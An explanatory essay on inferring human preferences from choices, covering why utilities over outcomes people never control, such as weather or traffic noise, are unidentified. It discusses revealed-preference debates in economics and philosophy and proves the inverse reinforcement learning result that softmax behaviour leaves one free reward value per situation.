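# Learning human preferences over outcomes that humans never get to choose between

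## What does it mean for an outcome to lie outside a person's choices?

Preference learning is the attempt to infer what people want from evidence about them, most often their choices. Economists do it to predict how buyers will respond to a new tax. AI researchers do it so that a machine can act on someone's behalf without a written list of everything that person cares about. But a choice shows only how a person ranks the options that were available at the time, and much that people care about, such as the weather or the noise in their street at night, was never among those options. For the weather, this gap matters only once an AI system can change it. Whether the system should make it rain then depends on whether the person wants rain, and everything the person has ever done may be consistent with either answer.

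### Preferences, utilities and choice sets

A preference is one person's ranking of one thing above another, such as tea over coffee or a quiet street over a short commute. A utility function represents a person's preferences with numbers, giving higher numbers to the things they prefer. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians took utility to measure pleasure or happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, when decision theorists today say that A has more utility than B for someone, they typically mean only that the person prefers A. These preferences need not be selfish. Someone who would rather give money away than spend it on dinner has a utility function that ranks the gift higher.

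The spacing of the numbers matters as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two utility functions that rank getting wet, carrying an umbrella and walking unencumbered in the same order but with different gaps between them. At a 60 per cent chance of rain, a person with one of these functions should take the umbrella and a person with the other should leave it at home. The gap between two outcomes is called a utility difference, and it measures how much better one is than the other by the person's own preferences. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every utility, doesn't change the preferences they describe, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Adding an amount to only some of the utilities can change those preferences, as the umbrella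 example below will show.

A choice set is the set of options a person can bring about in a given situation. If a café has only tea and coffee left, a customer's choice set contains tea, coffee and going without, even if the customer would prefer hot chocolate. Decision theorists distinguish these options from states, which the encyclopedia defines as "things outside the decision-maker's control which influence the outcome of the decision". An event outside a person's control therefore happens or doesn't happen regardless of what that person does, though someone else may be able to cause it.

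### The umbrella and the weather

Take a person who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to carry an umbrella. The weather is beyond their control. Their utilities are these:

| First table | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 6 | 2 |
| Sun | 7 | 10 |

In rain they take the umbrella, since 6 is more than 2. In sun they leave it, since 10 is more than 7. Now add 5 to both entries for rain:

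| Second table | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 11 | 7 |
| Sun | 7 | 10 |

The second table might describe a keen gardener, who minds getting wet exactly as much as the first person does but is glad of the rain. The two behave identically because, in both tables, taking the umbrella is worth 4 more than going without it in rain and 3 less in sun.

Uncertainty about the weather does not separate the two tables either. Suppose the person must decide the night before, when the forecast gives a probability $p$ of rain, and picks the option with the higher expected utility (the probability-weighted average of its utilities). The umbrella's advantage is $4p - 3(1-p)$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The extra 5 adds $5p$ to the expected utility of both options, so the person makes the same choice under either table whatever the forecast, and an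 observer cannot tell from those choices which table is theirs.

An AI that can change the weather needs to find out. Under the first table it should bring sun, because the best the person can do in sun is 10 and the best they can do in rain is 6. Under the second it should bring rain, by 11 to 10. The answer flips when the amount added to the rain entries passes 4, and the person's mornings with the umbrella put no bound on that amount at all. (Some philosophers would deny that there is any fact about which table is right if no choice of the person's could tell them apart. Suppose for the moment that there is one.)

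### When people choose inconsistently

Real people sometimes leave the umbrella at home in the rain. The usual way to allow for this is softmax choice, a model in which better options are more likely, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(u(a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{b}\exp(u(b)/\lambda)}$$

Here $u(a)$ is the utility of option $a$, the sum runs over the choice set, and the scale $\lambda$ sets how erratic the person's choices are. With a scale of 1, the person in the first table takes the umbrella in rain with probability $e^6/(e^6+e^2)$, about 0.98, and leaves it at home in sun with probability about 0.95. With a scale of 4, the probability of taking the umbrella in rain falls to 0.73. As the scale shrinks towards zero, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

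Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call such a chooser "Boltzmann-rational" and note that the model is common in psychology, economics and AI. They interpret the randomness as a shortfall in rationality. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that the person always chooses the best option, based partly on considerations the observer cannot see.

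An observer can learn more from softmax choice than from perfectly consistent choice. If the person always takes the umbrella in rain, the observer learns only that taking it has a higher value than forgetting it (6 against 2 in the first table). If the person takes it about 55 times for every time they forget it, the observer can infer that the gap between the values is 4, at a scale of 1, because $e^4$ is about 55. This extra precision still doesn't distinguish the two tables. Under the second table, the probability of taking the umbrella in rain is $e^{11}/(e^{11}+e^7)$, where a factor of $e^5$ cancels and the result is again 0.98.

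### Learning a reward function from behaviour

Most choices come in sequences, and an action today can change what is possible tomorrow. Researchers describe this with an environment, which consists of the situations a person can be in, the actions available, and the probabilities with which actions lead from one situation to the next. In the umbrella example, the situations are rain and sun, and a rainy day might have a 70% chance of being followed by another, whatever the person carries. A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each action in each situation. For example, a person might carry an umbrella with probability 0.98 in rain and 0.05 in sun. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, and either of the two tables can be used as one. Researchers model the person as trying to make the sum of these numbers over time large.

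Discounting shrinks later rewards in that sum. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today, and the same reward a day later counts as 8.1. None of this changes whether the person carries the umbrella. Carrying it doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, so the future is the same either way, and each day's decision is the same as the one-morning decision. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general theorem that still leaves one free number for every situation when actions do affect what comes next.

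Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Rudolf Kalman asked a similar question about control systems in 1964, and economists were estimating preferences from sequences of choices by the 1980s. Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave three methods for solving it, intended for teaching machines skills by demonstration and for finding out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising.

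Learning reward functions from people appealed to AI researchers partly because these functions are hard to write by hand. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car, whose designer would have to decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. A reward function also stays useful when circumstances change, more so than a policy does. If the roads change, a policy copied from a driver is of little use, but a machine with the driver's reward function can work out a new policy. Some hoped to go much further. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable AI could use it to make the world better for people than they could make it themselves.

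Parts of this programme now run at scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used IRL on 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The methods that train language models on human judgements are related to IRL and, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, share its central assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. Learning preferences correctly will matter more with personal assistants, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), because they will have to infer what someone wants in tasks that person is not yet good at.

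Imitation requires less information from the data than the more ambitious goal does. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gave an algorithm that performs about as well as the expert it observes, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Similarly, a robot that only carries umbrellas can serve the person equally well with either table. The missing number matters only when the robot is given control of the weather.

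### What "identified" means

Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In the umbrella example, with a softmax scale of 1, the utility differences of 4 and 3 are identified, but the difference between a rainy day with the umbrella and a sunny day without it is not. The reward function is therefore partly identified, because the data narrow it down to a family of reward functions that would all produce exactly the observed behaviour. Both tables belong to this family, and so does every table made by adding one number to the rain row and another to the sun row.

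*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that more data of the same kind cannot help. In the weather example, a procedure takes the complete record of the person's mornings and outputs "sun" or "rain", perhaps with some randomness of its own. The record looks the same under both tables, so the procedure outputs "sun" with the same probability, $q$, under both. It is right with probability $q$ if the first table is true, and with probability at most $1-q$ if the second is. One of these is no higher than a half, so in the worst case the procedure does no better than a coin toss. This holds however many mornings are recorded, provided the records under the two tables are truly indistinguishable. A single observation of another kind could be enough to tell the tables apart.

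### Three ways for an outcome to go unchosen

Some events are outside anyone's control. A householder can bolt a bookcase to the wall, which is evidence of how much worse an earthquake is for them with a loose bookcase than with a bolted one. It doesn't show how bad the earthquake itself would be. But no agent can start or stop an earthquake, so none needs to know that to decide whether one should happen. Technology can change this, as in the umbrella example.

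Other outcomes are within a person's power, but the observer has never seen the person face the choice. Someone who has just moved into a flat with both a bath and a shower will show which they prefer within the week. More observation helps in such cases, provided the observer is right about what was in the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because they never notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts.

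Freedman and colleagues also simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds. In most of their randomised trials the error was too small to change the robot's plan, but in one case they built by hand, it left the robot badly wrong about what the person wanted. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at a goal square, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Similarly, a learner that assumes a person controls the rain, and sees them out under an umbrella, will infer that they wanted it to rain. To avoid such errors, an AI has to distinguish what it can do from what the person could have done.

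That separation matters most for events that only another agent controls. Danish car buyers choose their cars, for example, but the government sets the tax. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study that estimated buyers' preferences under Denmark's very high tax on new cars and used them to predict the effects of other taxes. It found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could leave most Danes better off and cut emissions. Purchases are good evidence of how much buyers care about the tax as part of the price, because people choose between prices all the time. They are much weaker evidence of how much buyers care about the country's total emissions, which one car barely changes.

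An AI could hold this sort of power over something as ordinary as traffic. Suppose a city gives control of its signals and tolls to a system that has learned residents' preferences from their recorded trips. Each night the system can send lorries round the ring road or through a residential district. A woman who lives in the district drives home every evening, and her trips are evidence of how she weighs travel time against hills in the traffic she encounters. She would make the same trips whether or not the lorries kept her awake, because she cannot reroute them and the noise will be there whichever way she drives home. Adding the same number, positive or negative, to all her entries for lorry nights therefore leaves her predicted trips unchanged, just as adding 5 to the rain row did not change the decision about the umbrella. Her neighbours' trips do not help either, since they cannot reroute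 the lorries.

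## Can someone have a preference that no choice could show?

Suppose a woman drives home the same way whether or not lorries pass her house at night. She presumably still minds if they keep her awake. Some economists would disagree, because on a view that goes back to the 1930s, a preference is a pattern in what someone chooses. On that view, if a woman who hates the noise and a woman who sleeps through it would make all the same choices, they have the same preferences. Most philosophers who have written on the question reject this view. If they are right, an AI that sends lorries past the woman's house can predict every trip she makes and still be wrong about what she wants.

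### Preference as a summary of choice

Economists once explained decisions by the pleasure people expected from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* credits Vilfredo Pareto with arguing that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on choices alone, because a ranking inside someone's head is no easier to observe than a pleasure.

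He replaced preferences with a requirement that choices be consistent. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state a simple version in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*: if someone picks an option from a large set, they also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. A customer who takes tea when a café has tea, coffee and hot chocolate should still take tea when the hot chocolate runs out. Anyone who meets this condition behaves exactly as if they were picking the top item on a fixed ranking, and an observer can work out the ranking from their choices. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger consistency condition recovers everything the theory of rankings implied about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of purchases. Beck (2024) observes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that a programme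 intended to remove utility from economics ended up producing tools for deriving it.

In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared this way of thinking to physics. Galileo's ball rolls down a slope as if to minimise a certain integral, and physicists find that description useful even though nobody thinks the ball wants anything. A physicist can also add a constant to the ball's potential energy without changing its path, so it makes no sense to ask which constant is the right one. If a utility function is only a device for predicting choices, then adding 5 to the rain row in the umbrella tables is the same kind of change.

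Beck separates two claims that are both often called revealed preference. The first, about evidence, is that economists should infer preferences only from choices. The second, about what preferences are, is that saying someone prefers X to Y just means that they choose X in certain circumstances where Y is available. Someone could accept the first claim and still think there is a truth about whether the umbrella-carrier likes rain, though not one that economists should investigate. If the second claim is right, there is no such truth. Defenders of the second claim usually limit it to economics, so they can accept that an economist who tells a waiter she prefers red wine may well be describing her state of mind.

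### Beliefs, wars and other people's moves

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought they had confused a legitimate wish for testable theories with a ban on mentioning subjective states. A standard objection to revealed preference is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who doesn't know about the mistake will conclude that Sam loves wasabi. The observer also can't work out Sam's beliefs from behaviour first, because that requires knowing what Sam wants.

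Sam's case shows that choices need interpreting, but not that a preference could stay hidden from an observer who knew all of the person's beliefs. Some preferences about the distant future might. A person alive today can prefer that there be no wars in the twenty-second century, though they will almost certainly be dead by then and can do almost nothing about it in the meantime. An observer who knew everything they believed and had a record of everything they ever bought might find no trace of this preference.

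Game theory gives an exact version of this, with another player in place of the weather. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Adam and Eve each play either Dove, the cooperative move, or Hawk. The first column of numbers below gives Adam's utilities from *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011). The second adds 2 to his utility for each outcome in which Eve plays Hawk.

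| Outcome | Adam's utility | With 2 added when Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Both play Dove | 3 | 3 |
| Adam plays Hawk, Eve plays Dove | 4 | 4 |
| Adam plays Dove, Eve plays Hawk | 1 | 3 |
| Both play Hawk | 2 | 4 |

In both columns, Adam's payoff is 1 higher if he plays Hawk, whatever Eve does. In the first column, he prefers both of them playing Dove (3) to both playing Hawk (2), which is why people call the game a dilemma. In the second, he prefers both playing Hawk (4) to both playing Dove (3). We can't tell from his choices which column describes his preferences, because he never gets to choose between those two outcomes.

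The game theorist Ken Binmore has defended the idea that payoffs in games are revealed preferences. He asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had played Dove, and what he would do if he knew that she had played Hawk, and each time assigns the larger payoff to the move Adam would make. Adam's answers rank 4 above 3 and 2 above 1, but they don't show how he ranks mutual Dove (3) against mutual Hawk (2). Lehtinen objects that Adam is never in either situation while playing. If we may consider choices that the players don't face, we may also ask whether Adam would pick mutual Dove or mutual Hawk, but his behaviour in the game doesn't answer that.

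Rubinstein and Salant think economists cannot avoid relying on preferences that no choice could show. Suppose two friends always meet at the worse of two cafés because each expects the other to go there. Both would be better off if they both switched to the other café, which an economist would call a Pareto improvement. But each friend controls only where they go, so neither one's choices reveal that they would like both of them to switch. Most Pareto improvements require several people to change what they do, so economists who recommend them are relying on what Rubinstein and Salant call mental preferences. These are attitudes a person can have without facing any choice. Their examples include liking one season more than another and having views about what to do as emperor of Rome.

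They also describe someone who knows what would make them happy but, through some fault or bad rule of thumb, always does the opposite. This person's choices are consistent, so an economist can derive a utility function from them, but it ranks outcomes in the reverse order of the person's preferences. The choices mislead even about options the person has. If such a person is possible, choices are at most evidence of preferences.

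### The case for the defence

Revealed preference has new defenders among philosophers. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) holds that preferring one outcome to another means, roughly, that one chooses it when both are available, or would if they were. This definition is attractive because it requires no assumptions about what goes on in the chooser's mind. A theory of consistent choice therefore covers people who choose from habit, impulse, a sense of duty or careful calculation, as well as the rats and pigeons to which researchers have applied decision theory.

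Thoma also doubts that people have mental states detailed enough to be the preferences of decision theory. For example, a woman drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, a theorist has to describe the options in more detail, such as coffee on a relaxed day and tea before a meeting. But on a relaxed day the woman just likes coffee, and she hasn't formed an attitude to the more specific option of coffee when there is no meeting.

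Beck replies that a preference could be whatever process inside the woman produces her choices, whether or not she is conscious of all of it. This also leaves the details of the process open, so it has the same advantages. It also allows an observer to be wrong about her preferences. Someone who only ever saw her on relaxed days might report that she always prefers coffee, which would fit every choice they saw but misdescribe the process. I would add, in Thoma's defence, that this is only a problem for someone who identifies preferences with actual choices. Thoma counts hypothetical choices too, and these include the woman choosing tea on days when she isn't relaxed.

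Thoma and Beck disagree in a similar way about the objection from belief. Thoma accepts that economists must describe options as the chooser sees them, so they must say that Sam chose something he took for avocado cream. She would also include any feature that would change the choice if the chooser believed the option had it, and she thinks economists can apply this rule without making claims about motives. Beck answers that a feature changes someone's choice because they care about it, so listing such features amounts to listing motives.

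Defining preferences as choices also makes it hard to explain choices by preferences, as economists do. If preferring the vegetarian dish is the same thing as choosing it, the explanation is that the diner chose it because they chose it. Kate Vredenburgh and others have replied that one choice can help to cause another, using a theory on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Beck asks what such an intervention would look like. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea, and would also pick a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If a bystander pushes her hand towards the tea, she will still want the coin toss for coffee, because her liking for coffee produces both choices and the push hasn't changed it.

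The defenders can still try to restate every preference as a rule about what someone would choose in different circumstances. Beck objects with an example from Francesco Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money towards the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is evidence that their preferences differ, even before any choice shows it.

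If the neighbours began to give, Tony would give too and Vince would not, so a defender can say that a choice would show the difference between them. But a housebound neighbour might love to hear the carols through her window, though never enough to pay for them. She and Vince would both keep their money in every circumstance, even though she hopes for the fair and he dreads it. To find a choice that separates them, we have to imagine giving them a power that neither has, such as deciding alone whether the fair takes place.

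### Savage's impossible acts

Decision theorists have long needed imaginary powers of this kind. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, perhaps the most admired account of rational choice under uncertainty, starts from a person's preferences among acts and derives their probabilities and utilities. Gaifman and Liu (2018) explain what this requires in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. Savage defines an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. To compare two consequences, he uses constant acts, which produce the same consequence in every state. One consequence is better than another if the person prefers the act that always yields the first to the act that always yields the second.

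Many constant acts are impossible. Gaifman and Liu imagine a traveller who chooses a plane over a train, then learns at the airport that the airline has cancelled her flight. "Arrived by plane" is a consequence of her act if the flight runs, and the corresponding constant act would have her arrive by plane even if the flight is cancelled. In the umbrella example, one constant act is to walk under an umbrella in the rain even when it is sunny.

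Savage's method also requires gambles that nobody could offer. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. A choice involving such a toss would distinguish between the two umbrella tables. Suppose the person can have either certain rain with an umbrella, or a toss that brings sun on heads and rain on tails, with no umbrella in either case. Under the first table, the certain rain is worth 6 and the toss is worth the average of 10 and 2, which is also 6, so the person is indifferent. Under the second table, the rain is worth 11 and the toss 8.5, so the person prefers the rain. The theory can determine the missing number this way, but only by assuming that the person already ranks options that involve control of the weather. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on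 the forum LessWrong, gives another example, an act that makes a nuclear attack depend on a coin flip.

Gaifman and Liu prove that Savage needed only two constant acts, far fewer than he assumed, provided that one is better than the other and that each act has only finitely many possible consequences. This improvement doesn't help much with the gardener. If she cares about rain for its own sake, no full description of a rainy day is also a description of a sunny one, so even two constant acts are too many to assume. Using prizes of £10 and £20 instead would assume that £10 on a wet day leaves her exactly as well off as £10 on a dry one, which is the question at issue.

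Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, avoids the impossible acts. In it people rank propositions, and we can think of the ranking as how welcome each would be as news. The utility of a proposition A is an average over the ways in which it might be true:

$$U(A) = P(B \mid A)\,U(A \text{ and } B) + P(\text{not } B \mid A)\,U(A \text{ and not } B)$$

Let A be "it rains tomorrow" and B be "I have my umbrella". Suppose, as in the softmax example, that each person expects to carry their umbrella with probability 0.98 in rain and 0.05 in sun. Under the first table, news of rain has a utility of 5.92 and news of sun 9.85. Under the second, news of rain has a utility of 10.92 and news of sun is still 9.85. So the person with the first table is sorry to hear a forecast of rain, and the person with the second is pleased. Neither has to imagine controlling the weather,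 so they keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. According to Broome, Jeffrey thought this was the main advantage of his theory.

News is not always a good guide to action, however. Seeing the neighbours set out with umbrellas is bad news for someone who wants sun, but taking away the umbrellas wouldn't improve the weather. Critics have raised this kind of objection to Jeffrey's theory as an account of how to decide. Broome thinks the objections may succeed without undermining the theory as an account of what people value. An AI that learned someone's ranking of news would have to separate what they like about rain from what they think rain indicates.

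### What someone would choose if they could

Economists often avoid these complications by defining a person as preferring A to B if they would choose A if they had the choice. Broome (1999) adopts this definition for the sake of argument in *Ethics out of Economics*, but notes that it must be amended to handle indifference. Buridan's donkey starves between two equally good bales of hay, but a person who is indifferent between two options still picks one, and the definition would count that as preferring it.

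For the weather, the definition works fairly well. If a lever controlled the weather, the gardener would set it to rain and the other umbrella-carrier would set it to sun. So there is a fact about which table is right, and someone who thinks of preferences as dispositions to choose can accept it. (Whether people can report such dispositions accurately is a question for survey research.) But the definition runs into difficulty because having the lever gives the gardener new reasons. If her neighbours are having an outdoor wedding, she may choose sun out of conscience, even though she would have been delighted to wake up to rain that nobody had caused.

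Some outcomes lose their value if someone chooses them. Suppose a woman wants her brother to apologise without being asked, and she has a button that would make him apologise. She may well refuse to press it, because an apology produced by a button is worth less to her than silence. The definition would then imply that she prefers no apology, even though an unprompted one is what she wants most. Asking whether she would choose an unprompted apology doesn't help, because an apology she brings about by choosing it is not unprompted.

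A surprise gift looks similar but is a little easier. She could choose the gift, then take a pill that makes her forget choosing it, and it would still surprise her. No pill would help with the apology, because she cares where it came from. Her brother can bring about what she wants, but she can't. An assistant that reminded him to apologise would spoil the apology just as the button would.

Amartya Sen argues that the act of choosing can matter to the chooser. His *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) describes a garden party guest who would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but who will not rush to take it. The guest's choices therefore suggest a preference for less comfortable chairs. Sen counts the way an outcome comes about as part of the outcome. Being led to the best chair is then a different outcome from grabbing it, and the guest can prefer being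 led there to everything else at the party without being able to choose it.

### Home, Rome and the mountains

Once descriptions include how an outcome came about, they can make almost any behaviour look consistent. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from Broome. Maurice would stay at home rather than go to Rome, go to Rome rather than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering rather than stay at home, so his preferences seem circular. Maurice replies that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering but not if he could have gone to Rome, so he counts these as two different outcomes. He can then rank all four outcomes without a circle, from best to worst: home having turned down Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home having turned down mountaineering.

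The new ranking contains a comparison that Maurice can never act on. It puts staying at home after turning down Rome above mountaineering, but whenever mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. Broome calls a preference practical if the person could face the choice, and nonpractical if they could not. He objects that anyone could do what Maurice has done. If outcomes count as different whenever the rejected alternatives differ, a rule against circular preferences no longer rules out any pattern of practical preferences.

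*Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) uses this against a position that descends from David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, which is also a choice nobody faces. A moderate Humean, as Broome defines the term, holds that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are, with circular preferences the usual example. To stop Maurice's manoeuvre, she would have to say that it is irrational to care about certain differences between outcomes. That would condemn a single preference, which a Humean can't do. Broome concludes that she must allow any pattern of practical preferences.

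James Dreier, replying on the moderate Humean's behalf, would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and home-having-turned-down-Rome. If Maurice prefers home, the distinction he drew reflects something he cares about, and he is rational. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed it but didn't care about the difference, he is not rational. This reply relies on nonpractical preferences to save the rule against circles, so a moderate Humean who accepts it can't also hold that preferences are nothing but choices people could make.

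Mamou doubts that Dreier's test picks out the right people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. That is a good reason for her circular choices, but nothing in it suggests that she would rank staying home after turning down Rome above mountaineering, so she may fail the test. Alanis has the same reason and also happens to have that preference, so she passes, even though the preference doesn't explain her choices. Mamou concludes that rankings of impossible pairs can be evidence about whether someone is rational without being what makes them rational. Mamou and Dreier disagree about what nonpractical preferences can justify, but both assume that people have them.

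### What there is to learn

If preferences are only patterns in actual choices, an AI that controls the weather cannot learn whether the umbrella-carrier likes rain, because there is no fact to learn. Making it rain would neither satisfy nor violate her preferences. If preferences are defined by hypothetical choices, the AI can learn what people would do with the controls in the cases of the rain and the lorries, but there is still no sensible answer about the apology. If preferences are mental states, people can have them in all of these cases, and regret like Tony's or pleasure at a forecast is evidence of them. The apology and the housebound neighbour seem to me good reasons to think that preferences are mental states.

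Even so, a person may not have a settled preference about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in preferences: those that reflection would fill in exactly one way, those it could fill in several ways, and those that nothing could fill. Everyday choices close many gaps, because someone standing at the door in the rain has to take the umbrella or leave it. But the woman on the lorry route has never had to decide how much longer a drive she would accept for a quiet night. Thoma's doubt about whether people have such finely detailed attitudes is most plausible here. The woman surely dislikes the noise, but if she had to give the city's system a figure for that trade-off, she might be deciding for the first time.

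## What does observed behaviour leave undetermined?

Suppose the woman on the lorry route does have a settled preference about everything, and a researcher can watch her for as long as they like. The researcher also knows where each of her actions can lead, how steeply she discounts the future and how erratically she chooses. Many different reward functions will still fit her behaviour exactly. Cao and colleagues found a formula that gives all of them if she follows the softmax rule. A few extra assumptions can remove the uncertainty about her preferences over things she controls, such as her housework, but they don't help at all with her preferences about the lorries, which she doesn't control.

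### Softmax choice over time

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can compare the two options and stop there. When today's action affects tomorrow, the softmax rule has to compare long-run values instead. The value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

$$Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

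Here $f$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$. $V$ gives the value of being in a situation, which is a softened maximum over the actions available there:

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

If one action is far better than the rest, $V(s)$ is very close to the value of that action. If there are two actions and they are equally good, $V(s)$ is higher than either by $\lambda \log 2$, or about 0.7 when the scale $\lambda$ is 1. Machine learning researchers often treat this excess as a bonus for acting unpredictably, though Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would want one. Economists treat it as the benefit of being able to pick whichever option suits her on the day. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts predict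 exactly the same data. On either account, she takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$$

### Every reward function that fits

Now suppose the researcher has watched long enough to know the policy $\pi$. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each situation. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function both produces $\pi$ and makes $v(s)$ the value of being in situation $s$:

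$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

The first term comes from the data and is higher for actions she takes more often. The other two terms add the value $v$ of her current situation and subtract the discounted value of the one she is likely to be in next. Her behaviour doesn't constrain $v$, so the researcher can set it to anything.

The proof has two halves. To see that every compatible reward function has this form, take the formula for $\pi$ and replace $Q$ with its definition. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives

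$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s)$$

Solving for $f$ gives the theorem's formula, with $V$ in place of $v$.

To see that every choice of $v$ works, start from the theorem's formula and try $v$ as the value function. The discounted terms cancel, so $Q(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The softened maximum of these values is

$$\lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\exp\big(v(s)/\lambda\big) = v(s)$$

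because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ satisfies the equation that defines $V$. Cao and colleagues then show that no other function satisfies it, provided the discount factor is below 1. Putting these values back into the softmax rule returns the policy the researcher started with.

The woman's housework gives a small example. Each evening she either cleans or rests. If she cleans, the house is tidy the next day, and if she rests, it is messy. She cleans on half of all evenings, whatever state the house is in. With a scale of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, both of these reward functions fit:

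| Situation and action | Indifferent | House-proud |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy house, cleans | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Tidy house, rests | −0.7 | 9.3 |
| Messy house, cleans | −0.7 | −9.7 |
| Messy house, rests | −0.7 | −0.7 |

In the indifferent version, $v$ is zero everywhere. She cares about neither tidiness nor effort, so she cleans half the time, at random. In the house-proud version, $v$ is 10 for a tidy house and 0 for a messy one. She gets 10 more from a tidy house than from a messy one, and an evening's cleaning takes away 9. She still cleans half the time, because a tidy house tomorrow is worth 9 to her today, which exactly offsets the effort. A cleaning robot would greatly help the house-proud woman but would be useless to the indifferent one.

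The reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of situation and action. Her behaviour supplies two, the probability of cleaning in each situation, so two remain free. In general, $n$ situations with $k$ actions each require $nk$ rewards, and the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves $n$ free numbers, one per situation. One of these corresponds to raising every reward by the same amount, which makes no difference, so only one free number matters in the house.

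It is generous to assume that the researcher knows the scale and the discount factor. Doubling both the scale and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour can't determine the two separately. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, follow standard practice by setting the scale to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units. They also take the discount factor as known, since working it out from choices requires further assumptions or other data. Even if the researcher knows both exactly, behaviour still doesn't determine the free number for each situation.

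### Potential shaping

Economists proved this result first. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar, who showed in 2002 that in economic models of repeated choice, two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities can differ only by a function of the situation, in the way the theorem describes.

Machine learning researchers already knew a related fact. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell were looking for ways to give a learning machine extra rewards as hints without changing which behaviour was best. Their answer, called potential shaping, attaches a number to each situation. The machine receives the discounted number for the situation it enters, minus the number for the one it leaves. The theorem's $v$ terms do the same with the signs reversed. Over a whole sequence of situations, they add up to

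$$v(s_0) - \gamma v(s_1) + \gamma v(s_1) - \gamma^2 v(s_2) + \gamma^2 v(s_2) - \dots = v(s_0)$$

Everything after the first term cancels, so shaping changes the total by an amount that depends only on where the woman starts, which she cannot control.

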